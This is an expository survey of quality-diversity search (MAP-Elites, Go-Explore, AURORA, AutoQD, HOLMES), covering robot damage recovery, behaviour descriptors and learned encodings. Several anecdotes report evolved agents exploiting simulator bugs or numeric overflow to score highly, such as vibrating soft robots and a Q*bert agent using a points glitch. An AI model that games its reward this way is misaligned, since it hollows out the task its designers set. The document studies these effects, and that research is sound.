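Damaging a robot is one way to test how useful its archive is under new conditions. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues mapped the gaits of an intact six-legged robot, then damaged the robot and had it search the map for a gait that still worked. The same project also filled a cell that the team had thought impossible to fill.

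### A map of gaits

The robot has 18 motors, three per leg. A controller is a list of 36 numbers that set how far each joint swings, when it swings and how long it stays raised. Fitness is the distance the robot covers in a chosen direction in five seconds. The descriptor is the usual six numbers, the share of time each foot touches the ground. In the map, each number takes one of five values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1), which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells.

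Cully and colleagues ran MAP-Elites in a physics simulator for 40 million evaluations per map, which took about two weeks on a 16-core computer. A finished map held about 13,000 gaits, filling 83% of its cells. In a separate comparison with half that budget, random sampling filled only 55% of the cells, and its elites averaged 0.06 meters per second, versus 0.22 for MAP-Elites.

### Finding a gait after damage

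The map gives the speed of each gait on an intact, simulated robot. After an injury many of these speeds are wrong, but nobody tells the robot which ones or what has broken. It tries the gait with the best prediction, measures its actual speed, and corrects the predictions for similar gaits. After one test of a gait χ, the corrected prediction for another gait x is approximately

prediction(x) + k(x, χ) × [measured(χ) − prediction(χ)].

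The weight k is 1 when two gaits have the same descriptor and falls toward 0 as their descriptors differ more. With the paper's settings, k is about 0.75 when two gaits differ by 0.25 in one foot's ground contact, and about 0.06 when they differ by 1.

Suppose the map predicts 0.40 meters per second for gait A, but the damaged robot manages only 0.10, an error of −0.30. Gait B differs from A by 0.25 in one foot, so its predicted speed drops from 0.38 to about 0.15. Gait C constantly uses a leg that A never puts down, so its prediction barely changes, from 0.36 to 0.34. The robot therefore skips B and tries C. A single failure can rule out a whole family of similar gaits.

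After several tests, a method called a Gaussian process combines the corrections. It also estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and the robot gives a small bonus to gaits in untested regions. The robot stops when a gait it has tried reaches at least 90% of the best speed still predicted anywhere in the map. For example, it stops if C reaches 0.32 and no remaining prediction exceeds 0.35.

Cully and colleagues damaged the physical robot by shortening one leg by half, cutting power to one leg, or removing one or two legs. A standard hand-written gait slowed from 0.24 meters per second on the intact robot to about 0.04 on the damaged one. The gaits the robot found had median speeds between 0.17 and 0.24, depending on the damage. Finding one took a median of eight tests and 66 seconds. Most runs took less than two minutes, the paper's headline figure, but one in twenty took 134 seconds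 or longer.

Most of this success came from the archive rather than from how the tests were chosen. In simulations that removed one leg at a time, the full method reached 0.26 meters per second after 17 tests. Picking gaits from the archive at random and keeping the best reached 0.21. The same kind of prediction-guided search reached only 0.04 when it worked directly on the 36 controller parameters without an archive.

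None of the simulations that built the map included a damaged robot, so the search never tested whether the robot could walk with a missing leg. But the descriptor measured how much each leg touched the ground, which is closely related. When the robot lost its middle left leg, good gaits remained in the part of the map where that leg rarely touched the ground.

Slopes are a harder case, because the share of ground contact on a flat floor doesn't obviously predict how well a gait will work on a hill. In simulation, damaged robots using maps built on flat ground still found gaits faster than 0.2 meters per second on slopes of up to 10 degrees, within 15 tests. Results were worse on steeper slopes, which the researchers attribute mainly to the simple controller and the robot's limited sensors. The archive contained gaits that worked on slopes even though it had no axis for slope, but finding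 them required someone to think of testing on a tilted floor.

### Eleven descriptors and a random one

Cully and colleagues also tested how much the choice of descriptor mattered. They wrote ten alternatives to ground contact, including the tilt of the body, the energy each leg uses and the force each leg puts on the ground. To imitate a designer with no insight into walking, they also picked six numbers at random from the 63 in the eleven hand-written descriptors. They then built new maps in simulation and removed each leg in turn. The table gives walking speeds in meters per second for some of these descriptors.

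| Descriptor | Median after 17 tests | Slowest 5% of runs, at most | Median after 150 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground contact of each foot | 0.241 | 0.19 | 0.277 |
| Deviation from a straight, steady path | 0.241 | 0.14 | 0.287 |
| Force of each leg on the ground | 0.237 | 0.15 | 0.299 |
| Each leg's share of the total force | 0.204 | 0.08 | 0.266 |
| Six numbers drawn at random | 0.232 | 0.14 | 0.274 |

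Every descriptor gave a median speed above 0.20 after 17 tests, and Cully and colleagues conclude that the choice of descriptor is not critical. The medians support this, but the descriptors differ more in their slowest runs. When the descriptor was each leg's share of the force, the slowest twentieth of runs reached no more than 0.08, less than half the figure for ground contact.

The comparison also measures only forward speed, which was the fitness in all these maps. It shows that many descriptors keep a varied stock of fast gaits, but it didn't test whether they would keep the same unusual abilities. Even the random descriptors came from a list that people had written for walking robots.

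### Walking without feet

MAP-Elites filled the cell of the ground-contact map that has a zero for all six feet. The team had assumed this cell would stay empty, since a robot can hardly walk if its feet never touch the ground. Puzzled, the researchers watched a video of the run and saw that the simulated robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows with its feet in the air. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes, describes the episode.

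The program excluded the first few tenths of a second from the measurement so that the descriptor would reflect the steady gait and not the starting position. This helped because the moments before the robot turned over could otherwise have counted as ground contact.

The team could see from the map that the cell was filled, which surprised them, but not that the robot was walking on its elbows. They couldn't have told a new gait from a fault in the contact sensors using only the six zeros and a fitness score. They watched this run because they had believed that the cell must stay empty.

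A different descriptor might have hidden the elbow-walking gait. In a map of each leg's energy use, no cell is set aside for walking without feet, so an elbow walker could have shared a cell with ordinary gaits. Three of the ten alternative descriptors average the angle of each lower leg over the time steps when it touches the ground. If a robot keeps its lower legs in the air, the formula as written divides by zero and gives no descriptor.

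Nobody reports examining the rest of the map as carefully. Watching 13,000 gaits for five seconds each would take about 18 hours, and Cully and colleagues made eight such maps for their main experiments. Cells that looked unremarkable may contain equally odd gaits.

Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites to collect controllers for a robot arm that moved a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to do little more than push the box about. According to Lehman and colleagues, some controllers made the arm hit the box at just the right angle to force the fingers apart, so that the gripper clamped onto the box and could carry it to a wide range of positions.

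As with the crate in the blocked passage, rewarding variety in position also rewarded an ability that no axis measured, because a firm grip could reach places that clumsy pushing couldn't. Lehman and colleagues don't say whether the researchers first noticed the unexpected positions or the forced grasp.

### Soft bodies and a flaw in the simulator

Mouret and Clune applied MAP-Elites to robot bodies instead of controllers. Each simulated soft robot fits in a 10 by 10 by 10 grid of small cubes called voxels. Each voxel is empty or holds one of four materials: stiff bone, soft tissue, or one of two muscles that contract at opposite times. An evolved network takes a voxel's position and determines what goes there. Fitness is the distance the robot covers in ten simulated seconds.

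In earlier work on the same task, Clune and others had tried many settings and environments to get evolution to use more bone, but it rarely did. Rewarding bone directly might have produced bodies with far too much of it. Mouret and Clune instead made the share of bone one axis of the map and the share of filled voxels the other, and divided each axis into 128 intervals, which gave 16,384 cells.

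Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with an evolutionary algorithm that selected for distance alone and with one that also rewarded variety in the same two features. MAP-Elites had significantly better coverage and global reliability than both (p < 0.002). Its precision was significantly worse (p < 0.01), and the best scores did not differ significantly. These results come from few runs. They started ten of each kind but included only those that had finished: eight for MAP-Elites, seven for the plain algorithm and five for the one that rewarded variety.

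The maps contained the bony bodies that the search without a bone axis had missed. Among robots with about three quarters of their voxels filled, one series ran from a quick, flexible two-legged body that resembled a rabbit to a slow one with a heavy shell, like a turtle. Adding bone made most bodies slower. The method clearly succeeded, but the researchers already knew that bone was scarce and built the axis to bring it out. People had noticed the gap because they could see that one of the four materials hardly ever appeared.

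Mouret and Clune also found a pattern in the maps that they had not planned to look for. In a narrow band where about 7% of the voxels were filled, bodies moved much faster than those on either side. The elites in that band were upright sheets, all exactly one voxel wide, made of anything from pure muscle to mostly bone. Thickness was not an axis of the map, but its effect was visible because thin bodies happened to be fast and to fall in one column.

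The surprise here was the fitness of the cells, rather than which cells were full. A bright stripe across a map is easy to see, even if nobody has declared a region impossible beforehand. The sheets would not have stood out on the map if they had been spread over many columns or had been no faster than other bodies.

Mouret and Clune attribute the band to a quirk of the simulator that they don't identify. Lehman and colleagues describe a possible cause from the earlier soft-robot work. To save computing time, that simulator took larger time steps for bodies with fewer voxels. Some creatures shrank to a few voxels, sank into the ground between two steps, and were pushed upward each time the program corrected the error. The resulting vibration moved them quickly across the floor. Whether or not the same flaw helped the thin sheets, a real sheet of muscle and bone would presumably not share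 their advantage. The archive exposed a fact about the simulation, which is useful to its programmers but is little help in understanding soft robots.

### Cells from pixels and cells from game knowledge

Video games allow a more direct comparison between a generic descriptor and one that contains expert knowledge. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) tackled two Atari games with rare rewards. One of them, Pitfall, has only 32 rewards scattered over 255 rooms, and many actions reduce the score.

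Go-Explore keeps an archive of situations in one game, each with the actions that led there. It picks a stored situation, returns to it by restoring the saved state of the simulator, and takes random actions from there. As in MAP-Elites, a new situation fills an empty cell or replaces a worse entry. An entry is worse if its route scores lower or is longer. After this search, a network learns to play the game reliably under random disturbances by training on the best routes. A filled cell means that the player can get to a certain place, whereas in MAP-Elites it means that some policy behaves in a certain style.

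In the 2019 version, the program made the generic cells by turning each screen image gray, shrinking it to 11 by 8 pixels and limiting brightness to a few levels. Moments whose reduced images were identical shared a cell. The other kind of cell used facts about the game: the player's position and room and, for Montezuma's Revenge, the level and the rooms where the player had found the keys it was holding.

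In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison with an improved algorithm. It adjusted how it shrank images during the search, to avoid giving every image its own cell or merging too many into one cell. The mean scores of the final networks were as follows.

| Game and year of the paper | Cells from the screen image | Cells from game knowledge |
|---|---|---|
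| Montezuma's Revenge, 2019 | 43,763 | 666,474 |
| Montezuma's Revenge, 2020 | 43,791 | 1,731,645 |
| Pitfall, 2019 | none above zero | 59,494 |
| Pitfall, 2020 | 6,954 | 102,571 |

With generic cells and no information about what a ladder or a key was, the program scored almost four times the previous best on Montezuma's Revenge. By 2020 it also scored slightly above the human average of 6,463 on Pitfall. The search phase found routes with better-than-human scores in all 55 Atari games that Ecoffet and colleagues tried.

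Using game knowledge to define the cells still multiplied the 2020 scores by about 40 on Montezuma's Revenge and 15 on Pitfall, probably because the image-based cells conflated different situations. A player standing in a doorway with a key can reach places that a player without one can't, but the key may hardly change an image of 88 gray pixels. The cells based on game knowledge recorded keys because their designers knew that keys open doors.

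The cells account for only part of the difference. Knowing the player's position also let the program favor cells with unvisited neighbors. This greatly improved the results on Montezuma's Revenge but had little effect on Pitfall.

Ecoffet and colleagues also had a simulated robot arm put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. The arm received a reward only when the object reached the right shelf. Go-Explore, with hand-built cells, found many solutions for all four shelves. Some placed the object gently on the shelf and others threw it in. Both earned the same reward, so only the trajectories showed the difference.

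A second algorithm used the same cells but rewarded the robot for reaching rarely visited ones instead of returning it to stored states. It trained for 50 times as many simulation steps but never earned the task's reward. The robot never learned to grasp reliably, and most cells that required a grasp stayed empty.

### The surprises that people hear about

Lehman and colleagues gathered their anecdotes by writing to the mailing lists of researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 for a "greatest hits" collection. They say most such surprises are never published, because a researcher who finds that a creature has exploited a bug usually fixes the bug and starts again.

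The collection is good evidence that surprises happen, but we can't use it to estimate how often archives reveal what nobody anticipated, because people submitted only what they had noticed and thought worth telling. The 90 submissions could represent 900 odd behaviors if researchers notice one in ten, or 90,000 if they notice one in a thousand.

Many of the surprises also arose without any archive or behavior descriptor. A group at the University of Freiburg trained agents to play the Atari game Q*bert using a simple evolutionary method that selected only for score. One agent found a previously unknown bug that made the platforms blink and rapidly added points, which raised the best score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. To show that archives produce more surprises than ordinary search, someone would have to compare the two on the same problem and inspect both sets of results equally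 closely.

The anecdotes do show what made people look. Often a number was too good or too strange:

- Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump and saw some score almost ten times better than before. When he watched them, they were tall poles that toppled over and swung their feet into the air.
- Robert Feldt evolved a braking system for aircraft and got nearly perfect scores almost at once. Some of the forces had grown too large for the computer to store, and the program read them as zero.
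- David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen found that evolving a controller for a robot arm suddenly took five times as long. The arm's main motor was disabled, and the arm was turning itself by whipping its elbow around.

In each of these cases, the researchers had a precise expectation that a number could contradict. A behavior with an ordinary score in an ordinary cell gives no such signal, even if it works in an unexpected way. For example, one of Adrian Thompson's evolved circuits told two tones apart perfectly, as he had hoped, and it already appeared to be understood. He discovered that it depended on components not connected to the main circuit only when he removed them and performance dropped.

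Researchers can count what an archive misses when they already know what it should contain. Cully and colleagues did this with an arm with eight joints that had to drop a ball into a bin. Their maps sorted arm postures by the gripper's final position and kept the posture with the most even joint angles for each position. A typical map held about 11,200 postures. They then damaged the arm in 14 ways and tried each kind of damage with 15 maps, for 210 runs in all.

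For 12 kinds of damage, every run brought the gripper within five centimeters of the center of the bin. For the other two, the success rates were 60% and 80%, for a total of nine failures in 210 runs. Cully and colleagues explain that the map lacked the postures needed after this damage, mainly because the descriptor was too simple to capture all the important ways postures vary. The preference for even joint angles may have contributed, since a straighter posture replaced a bent one that reached the same point.

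The maps did not show that these postures were missing. The researchers found the gaps by measuring a damaged arm's distance from a bin.

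## Descriptors learned from the agents' own data

A learned descriptor starts from a much fuller record of each run than the gripper's final position used for the arm. The record might be, for example, a camera image or every joint angle over time. A model trained on the agents' own runs condenses it into a few numbers, so nobody has to decide beforehand what those numbers should describe.

### How AURORA works

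AURORA (Autonomous Robots Realising their Abilities) is a quality-diversity algorithm that learns its descriptor while it searches. Cully introduced it in 2019, and he and Luca Grillotti extended it in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*.

It relies on an autoencoder, a neural network with two halves. The encoder compresses its input into a short list of numbers, the code, and the decoder tries to rebuild the input from the code alone. Training adjusts both halves to make the rebuilt copy closer to the original, so the code has to capture what distinguishes one input from another. AURORA uses the code as the behavior descriptor:

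1. Generate random policies, run them and store the sensor data from each run. If the data are a color image of 64 by 64 pixels, that makes 12,288 numbers per run.
2. Compress each run's data into a code, which has 10 numbers by default, and file the policy by its code.
3. Copy and mutate stored policies, run the offspring, and add those that are new enough or better than a similar policy.
4. From time to time, train the autoencoder on the sensor data of all policies in the archive.
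5. Recompute every stored policy's code with the retrained encoder and refile the archive. Then return to step 3.

In the experiments, the autoencoder did not train until round 10, so the earliest codes came from a network with random weights. It then trained at growing intervals, in rounds 30, 60, 100, 150 and so on, because the archive changes more slowly later in the search.

A fixed grid wouldn't work here, since the range of the codes is unknown beforehand and changes with every training. Instead, a policy enters the archive if its code is farther than a distance d from every stored code. If d is too small, the archive grows until the search becomes very slow. If d is too large, hardly any new policy gets in. The program therefore adjusts d in every round:

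d ← d × [1 + K × (archive size − target size)].

With a target of 10,000 policies and the paper's K of 0.000005, an archive of 12,000 raises d by 1% per round, and an archive of 8,000 lowers it by 1%. A larger d blocks new policies but doesn't remove existing ones, so every ten rounds the program empties the archive and adds the policies back under the current d, which removes some of the surplus. Coverage fell when the researchers waited 500 rounds between refills. An archive stuck at 12,000 would raise d about 145-fold in that time, and the next refill would delete far too many policies.

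Retraining also changes which behaviors a region of the learned space represents. Two policies with very different codes in round 29 may have similar codes in round 30, even though their behavior hasn't changed, and one of them may then drop out of the archive. This makes coverage of the learned space hard to compare between runs. Grillotti and Cully measured their results on ordinary grids of hand-coded features instead.

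### Maze, six-legged robot and air hockey

They tested AURORA on three simulated tasks, with 20 repetitions of each:

| Task | Sensor data for AURORA | Hand-coded descriptor |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot in a maze | Image of the maze from above at the end of the run | Robot's final position |
| Six-legged robot | Image from above at the end of the run | Robot's final position |
| Arm that pushes an air-hockey puck | Position of the puck at 50 moments | Puck's final position |

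The main comparison was with the same algorithm using the hand-coded descriptor. Another comparison was with TAXONS (Task Agnostic eXploration of Outcome spaces through Novelty and Surprise), an earlier method by Paolo and colleagues that also gets its descriptor from an autoencoder. TAXONS builds on novelty search, so it ignores fitness. In each round it adds a fixed number of policies to its archive, either the most novel or the most surprising. A policy is surprising if the autoencoder reconstructs its data poorly.

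On a 40-by-40 grid of final positions, AURORA's coverage came close to the hand-coded version's in all three tasks, although AURORA learned its descriptors without any indication that position mattered. It covered the grid faster than TAXONS in every task, and in air hockey its coverage was significantly higher (p < 3 × 10⁻⁶). The comparison favored AURORA in one respect, because its sensor data always contained enough information to work out the final position. On the six-legged robot, novelty search with the hand-coded descriptor covered significantly more of the grid than any other method, including AURORA.

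AURORA's policies were about as fit as those from the hand-coded search in the first two tasks but significantly less fit in air hockey. In that task, the sensor data contain the puck's whole path, while the hand-coded descriptor records only its final position. AURORA therefore stored many different routes to the same spot, and fewer of its policies competed directly on energy use.

The researchers also measured variety that the hand-coded descriptor ignores. Among air-hockey shots ending in the same square, AURORA's followed significantly more varied routes. The six-legged robots ended their runs tilted at a wider range of angles, and in some repetitions they rolled onto their backs. The fitness measure rewarded only the direction the robot faced, so it gave no incentive to roll over. These behaviors entered the archive because a robot on its back looks different in the picture.

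With a code of only two numbers, AURORA found significantly fewer tilt angles than with longer codes, though it covered final positions about as well.

The maze results show that the learned space also depends on the history of the search. The image contains no more information than the robot's position, so a two-number code could in principle have reproduced the floor plan, but some robots that stopped close together had codes that were far apart. A new autoencoder trained from scratch on the same final archive produced a more orderly space. The original network had adjusted step by step to an unevenly explored maze, and its early mistakes apparently stayed in the code.

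A search can also damage its own descriptor. One variant of AURORA favored parents whose data the autoencoder reconstructed poorly, and its coverage on the six-legged robot dropped after 5,000 rounds. Grillotti and Cully suspect that the archive filled with outliers and that training on them made the autoencoder worse.

### Whole trajectories and half-rolls

A picture taken at the end of a run doesn't show how the robot got there. Grillotti and Cully (2022) point out in *Discovering Unsupervised Behaviours from Full-State Trajectories* that choosing such a picture and its camera angle already gives the algorithm a good deal of human knowledge. They therefore fed AURORA the six-legged robot's whole trajectory: 12 joint angles and the body's position and orientation, recorded 30 times over three seconds, for a total of 540 numbers per run.

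Their reason for alternating search and training comes from information theory. If H stands for entropy, used here as a measure of variety, then

H(trajectory) = H(code) + H(trajectory given the code).

The search spreads the codes out, which raises the first term on the right. Training is meant to shrink the last term, which measures how much trajectories vary in ways the code does not capture.

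The study used three hand-coded descriptors to compare archives: the robot's final position, each leg's share of time on the ground, and the robot's final orientation, which was meant to capture half-rolls that leave it on its back. For each descriptor, the researchers also ran an ordinary search that used it directly. They measured every archive by all three descriptors, with ten repetitions.

Searching with a hand-coded descriptor always covered that descriptor better than AURORA did. On the other two descriptors, however, the hand-coded search covered no more than AURORA and often less. The searches for varied positions and varied leg use never produced a robot that fell on its back, but AURORA produced some. A simpler descriptor, the average of each of the 18 data streams, never gave better coverage than AURORA and fell further behind when only high-scoring policies counted.

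The half-rolls are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers ran each method separately for each of the three tasks, and in a companion study of the same robot, AURORA used each task's own fitness measure. If that was also true here, AURORA's runs for the half-roll comparison favored robots on their backs, while the searches for positions and leg use did not. Grillotti and Cully had also already seen AURORA roll the robot over in 2021, with a fitness measure that didn't reward it. In a stricter test, one group would set the sensors, network and fitness measure before another group chose which capabilities to look for.

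### Steering the search toward a task

An archive that holds only 5,000 policies can't cover everything a robot might do. If the user wants the robot to walk forward, many of AURORA's policies are wasted on other behaviors. The companion study, Grillotti and Cully (2022), in *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms*, presents a variant that concentrates on a chosen task. Every ten rounds, a separate program tries to solve the task with the current archive and saves the policies that proved useful. A new policy's relevance is then

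relevance = 1 / (mean distance to the 15 nearest useful policies),

where the program measures distance between codes. It multiplies a new policy's distance from its neighbors by this relevance before comparing it with the threshold d.

Suppose the threshold d is 0.15 and two new policies each lie 0.10 from their nearest neighbor, too close to enter an ordinary archive. The first is on average 0.5 from the useful policies, so its relevance is 2. Multiplying its distance by its relevance gives 0.20, which is above d, so it is added. The second is on average 2 from the useful policies, so its relevance is 0.5, its scaled distance is 0.05, and it is rejected. The archive becomes dense around useful behavior and sparse elsewhere.

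In ten repetitions per task, the robot needed significantly fewer moves to walk to a series of targets with the relevance-guided archives than with AURORA's, although the hand-coded descriptor for final position worked best. For fast walking and half-rolls, the average policy in the relevance-guided archives suited the task significantly better than the average policy in AURORA's.

This focus reduced the variety of other behaviors. In the target-reaching task, the relevance-guided archive covered fewer ways of using the legs than AURORA's, though more than the hand-coded one. In the walking task, it also covered less overall, but it had significantly more variety among robots that walked at least 1.4 meters. Relevance guidance therefore helps a user who can name the task, but it makes the archive more likely to lose a capability nobody has thought of.

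### What compression drops

A learned descriptor keeps whatever its training rewards, which is usually large differences. For example, principal component analysis, a simple form of compression, finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary next most, and so on, and keeps only the first few.

Suppose each run yields two independent measurements. The distance the robot traveled has a variance of 9, and the distance it pushed a crate has a variance of 0.1. A code with one number will record the distance traveled, which keeps

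9 / (9 + 0.1) = 98.9%

of the variance. By that standard the compression is excellent, yet a robot that pushed the crate and one that didn't get the same code if they traveled equally far. Any capability visible only in the second measurement is lost, and no later calculation from the code can recover it.

Even the choice of units affects what the code keeps. If someone records the crate's movement in decimeters and leaves the robot's in meters, the variance of the crate measurement rises a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 10. The code will then keep the crate's movement and drop the distance the robot traveled, although the robots haven't changed.

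Autoencoders can learn curved relationships that principal components miss, but those trained on squared error also favor large differences. An object that covers four pixels of a 64-by-64 image makes up only about 0.1% of it, so an autoencoder can leave the object out of the rebuilt image with almost no penalty, even if it matters as much as the keys in Montezuma's Revenge. A robot on its back, by contrast, changes a large part of the image and has very different body angles. As one would expect, then, the behaviors AURORA found without anyone asking for them were conspicuous.

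People still choose which data the model receives. In the air-hockey task, the data contained the puck's path but not the arm's movements, so two different swings that sent the puck along the same path would always count as the same behavior. People also decide how long the code is and influence the training data. Someone has to assemble the training collection if the model trains beforehand on a fixed one. A model that trains on the archive, as in AURORA, learns mostly from behaviors the search has already found and kept.

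### AutoQD

The authors of Soft QD, Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, designed a method that requires no autoencoder. *AutoQD* describes a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. The formal name for this is the policy's occupancy measure,

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ × P(state s and action a at step t),

where P is a probability, the sum runs over all time steps t from 0, and γ is a number just below 1 that gives later steps less weight. With the paper's γ of 0.999, the thousandth step counts about 37% as much as the first.

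Under standard assumptions, different policies always have different occupancy measures, so in principle an occupancy measure describes a policy completely. In practice, it covers only the states that the policy reaches, so it doesn't show what a robot would do with a crate it never encounters.

A program can't store the frequency of every possible state, so AutoQD summarizes ρ with averages. Averaging the states themselves would lose too much. A robot that spends half its time at position −1 and half at +1 has the same average position, 0, as one that never leaves 0. But the average of cos(πx) is −1 for the first robot and +1 for the second. AutoQD therefore averages many cosines with random frequencies. For x, the combined list of state and action numbers, it computes

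φ(x) = √(2/D) × [cos(w₁·x + b₁), …, cos(w_D·x + b_D)],

where the program draws the frequencies w and offsets b at random once, and D is 100. The policy's embedding is then

ψ = the average over several runs of (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ φ(xₜ).

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that, as the number of runs and cosines grows, the distance between two embeddings approaches the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of how much the two occupancy measures differ.

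A grid in 100 dimensions would be unmanageable, so AutoQD shortens the embedding with principal component analysis:

desc = Aψ + c.

The matrix A keeps the main directions of variation among the policies in the archive, with fitter policies weighted more heavily. A and c also rescale each number so that it falls between −1 and 1 for most policies. The descriptor had four numbers in the main experiments. The proof covers only the 100-number embedding, so two policies with clearly different occupancy measures can still share a descriptor.

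AutoQD searches with CMA-MAE, a successor to CMA-ME. Each cell has a threshold, and the algorithm ranks a candidate by how far its fitness exceeds its cell's threshold. An accepted candidate moves the threshold only 1% of the way toward its fitness. If the threshold is 0 and a candidate scores 100, the threshold rises to 1, and a later candidate with a score of 60 still counts as an improvement of 59. The search therefore keeps exploring a promising region after one good find. AutoQD recalculates the descriptor in rounds 20, 50, 100, 200 and 300 of 500.

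### Where AutoQD wins and loses

The experiments used six simulated bodies that had to move forward, with three runs per method. The QD-scores in the table use hand-coded descriptors, mostly the share of time each foot touches the ground. The other measure, the quality-weighted Vendi Score, multiplies average fitness, scaled from 0 to 1, by the Vendi Score, which estimates how many clearly different policies a collection contains. For ten policies, the Vendi Score ranges from 1 if they are all copies to 10 if they are completely dissimilar.

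| Task | QD-score in units of 10,000: AutoQD | Hand-coded | AURORA | Quality-weighted Vendi Score: AutoQD | Hand-coded | AURORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 361.43 | 182.58 | 5.57 | 60.23 | 39.35 | 0.56 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | 30.78 | 24.91 | 11.35 | 1.35 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 1.84 | 1.20 | 1.06 | 1.94 | 1.35 | 0.66 |
| Swimmer | 21.31 | 11.09 | 8.05 | 6.04 | 3.17 | 3.09 |
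| Walker2d (two legs) | 18.36 | 11.39 | 7.71 | 7.22 | 9.08 | 1.11 |
| BipedalWalker (two legs) | 6.09 | 1.81 | 3.00 | 5.16 | 0.81 | 1.12 |

AutoQD had the highest QD-score in every task, even though this score is based on the expert's descriptors, which AutoQD did not use. It also filled more cells of the expert's map than the search that used that map directly. For the Ant, for example, AutoQD filled 2,046 cells and the direct search filled 918. Similarly, in the mazes, searching for varied final positions scored higher on variety in direction than searching for varied directions did.

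Part of the gap comes from the weak search used with the hand-coded descriptors. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis also ran those descriptors with PGA-MAP-Elites, which uses the reward gradient. It filled more of the expert's map than AutoQD on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, and less on the other three. The search in the table that used hand-coded descriptors did especially badly on BipedalWalker, where its best policy scored about 7, compared with 239 for AutoQD's best.

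The comparison with AURORA is also limited, because this version encoded only the last state of each run, as four numbers, and ran on CMA-MAE instead of AURORA's own search method. A variant that encodes whole trajectories did better in most tasks, and it filled more of the expert's map than AutoQD did on Hopper and Walker2d. The Vendi Score compares policies by the same kind of embedding that AutoQD uses to guide its search, although with a separate set of random cosines, so it tends to be higher for sets of policies that differ in the ways AutoQD searches for.

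Even so, AutoQD lost on the quality-weighted score in two tasks. On HalfCheetah it found many ways of sliding along the ground with small, fast leg movements, but they moved the agent slowly. On Walker2d it mostly varied the feet and missed gaits that lift the whole leg. With three runs, though, the Walker2d difference from the hand-coded search is within the margin of error.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis suspect that in both cases, stable behaviors such as sliding fill the archive early because they are easy to find. The principal components would then describe the differences among sliding robots, and the search would use that description to look for more of them. Giving fitter policies extra weight could make this worse, but removing the weights made no significant difference on Walker2d. A longer descriptor may help, since increasing its length from one number to four on BipedalWalker raised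 variety, though average fitness fell.

They also tested whether the archives contained walkers that could cope with changed friction or body mass, an ability no descriptor had measured. On BipedalWalker, the best policies in AutoQD's archive performed better across these changes than those of any other method. AURORA's came fairly close, with a total score of 1,309 over the range of frictions, compared with 1,430 for AutoQD. Many of AutoQD's policies failed after the changes, so a user would have to test the archive to find the ones that still worked.

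### One system, several descriptors

The archives AURORA built from whole trajectories were varied by three different measures, but an archive that is varied in one descriptor isn't always varied in another. Researchers have studied this with cellular automata, grids of cells in which each cell repeatedly updates its value according to its neighbors. Lenia is a continuous version of the best-known cellular automaton, Conway's Game of Life. Its cells have values between 0 and 1 instead of being either on or off, and they can form patterns that look like microscopic animals. The search varies the starting pattern and the update rule instead of a policy, and the resulting pattern takes the place of the behavior.

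Reinke, Etcheverry and Oudeyer (2019), in *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems*, searched Lenia with a method closely related to novelty search. In each round, the program picked a random target in the descriptor space, mutated the stored settings whose result had come closest to it, and ran Lenia with the mutated settings. An autoencoder learned the descriptor during the search. Half of its training examples came from the most recent rounds, so that the descriptor could adapt to new kinds of patterns.

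This was as efficient as a version whose autoencoder had trained beforehand on patterns that human experts had identified. A descriptor trained only on known patterns may also represent new ones badly, so Reinke and colleagues wanted to learn it during the search. Human choices also shaped the starting images. Random ones mostly produced patterns that spread over the whole space, so the researchers used a small network to generate structured ones that would make localized "animals" easier to find.

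Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer (2020), in *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems*, tested whether variety by one descriptor carries over to others. They built five descriptors of eight numbers each, three defined by hand and two learned from a database of Lenia patterns. They ran ten repetitions of a search with each descriptor, producing 5,000 patterns per search, and measured the variety of every collection by all five. For both learned and hand-defined descriptors, each search found patterns that were highly varied by its own descriptor but showed little variety by the others.

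The results for AURORA and Lenia are compatible. In AURORA, final position, leg use and orientation all strongly affect the 540 numbers that record the robot's trajectory, so a code that can reconstruct the whole trajectory has to reflect all three to some extent. In Lenia, a descriptor of overall texture may have little in common with one of an animal's shape, and eight numbers can't describe everything about a 256-by-256 image.

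Etcheverry and colleagues concluded that no single descriptor can define what makes patterns interesting, because that depends on who is looking. Their alternative, HOLMES, learns a growing tree of descriptors. It starts with one autoencoder. When that autoencoder stops getting better at reconstructing patterns, the program freezes it, sorts its patterns into two clusters, and trains a new autoencoder on each. The new autoencoders can reuse features the old one learned, and each can split again. The search picks its targets from the descriptors at the tree's leaves.

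Splitting can bring back a feature that compression had dropped. In the earlier example, suppose the variance of 9 arises almost entirely because the runs form two groups, centered at −3 and +3, with a variance of 0.02 inside each group. A one-number code for all the runs records which group a run belongs to. Within one group, however, the second feature accounts for 0.1 / 0.12, or about 83%, of the variance, so a new one-number code for that group will record that feature instead.

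A user can also guide the search by scoring a few patterns from each branch after each split, and the search then spends more time on the preferred branches. Etcheverry and colleagues simulated two users, one interested in localized animals and the other in stripes and spots. A search with a single learned descriptor served these two interests very unevenly. HOLMES reduced the imbalance, and a small amount of simulated feedback could steer it toward either interest. Cazenille's Multi-Container AURORA, which Grillotti and Cully cite, applies a similar idea to robots by learning several complementary descriptors at once.

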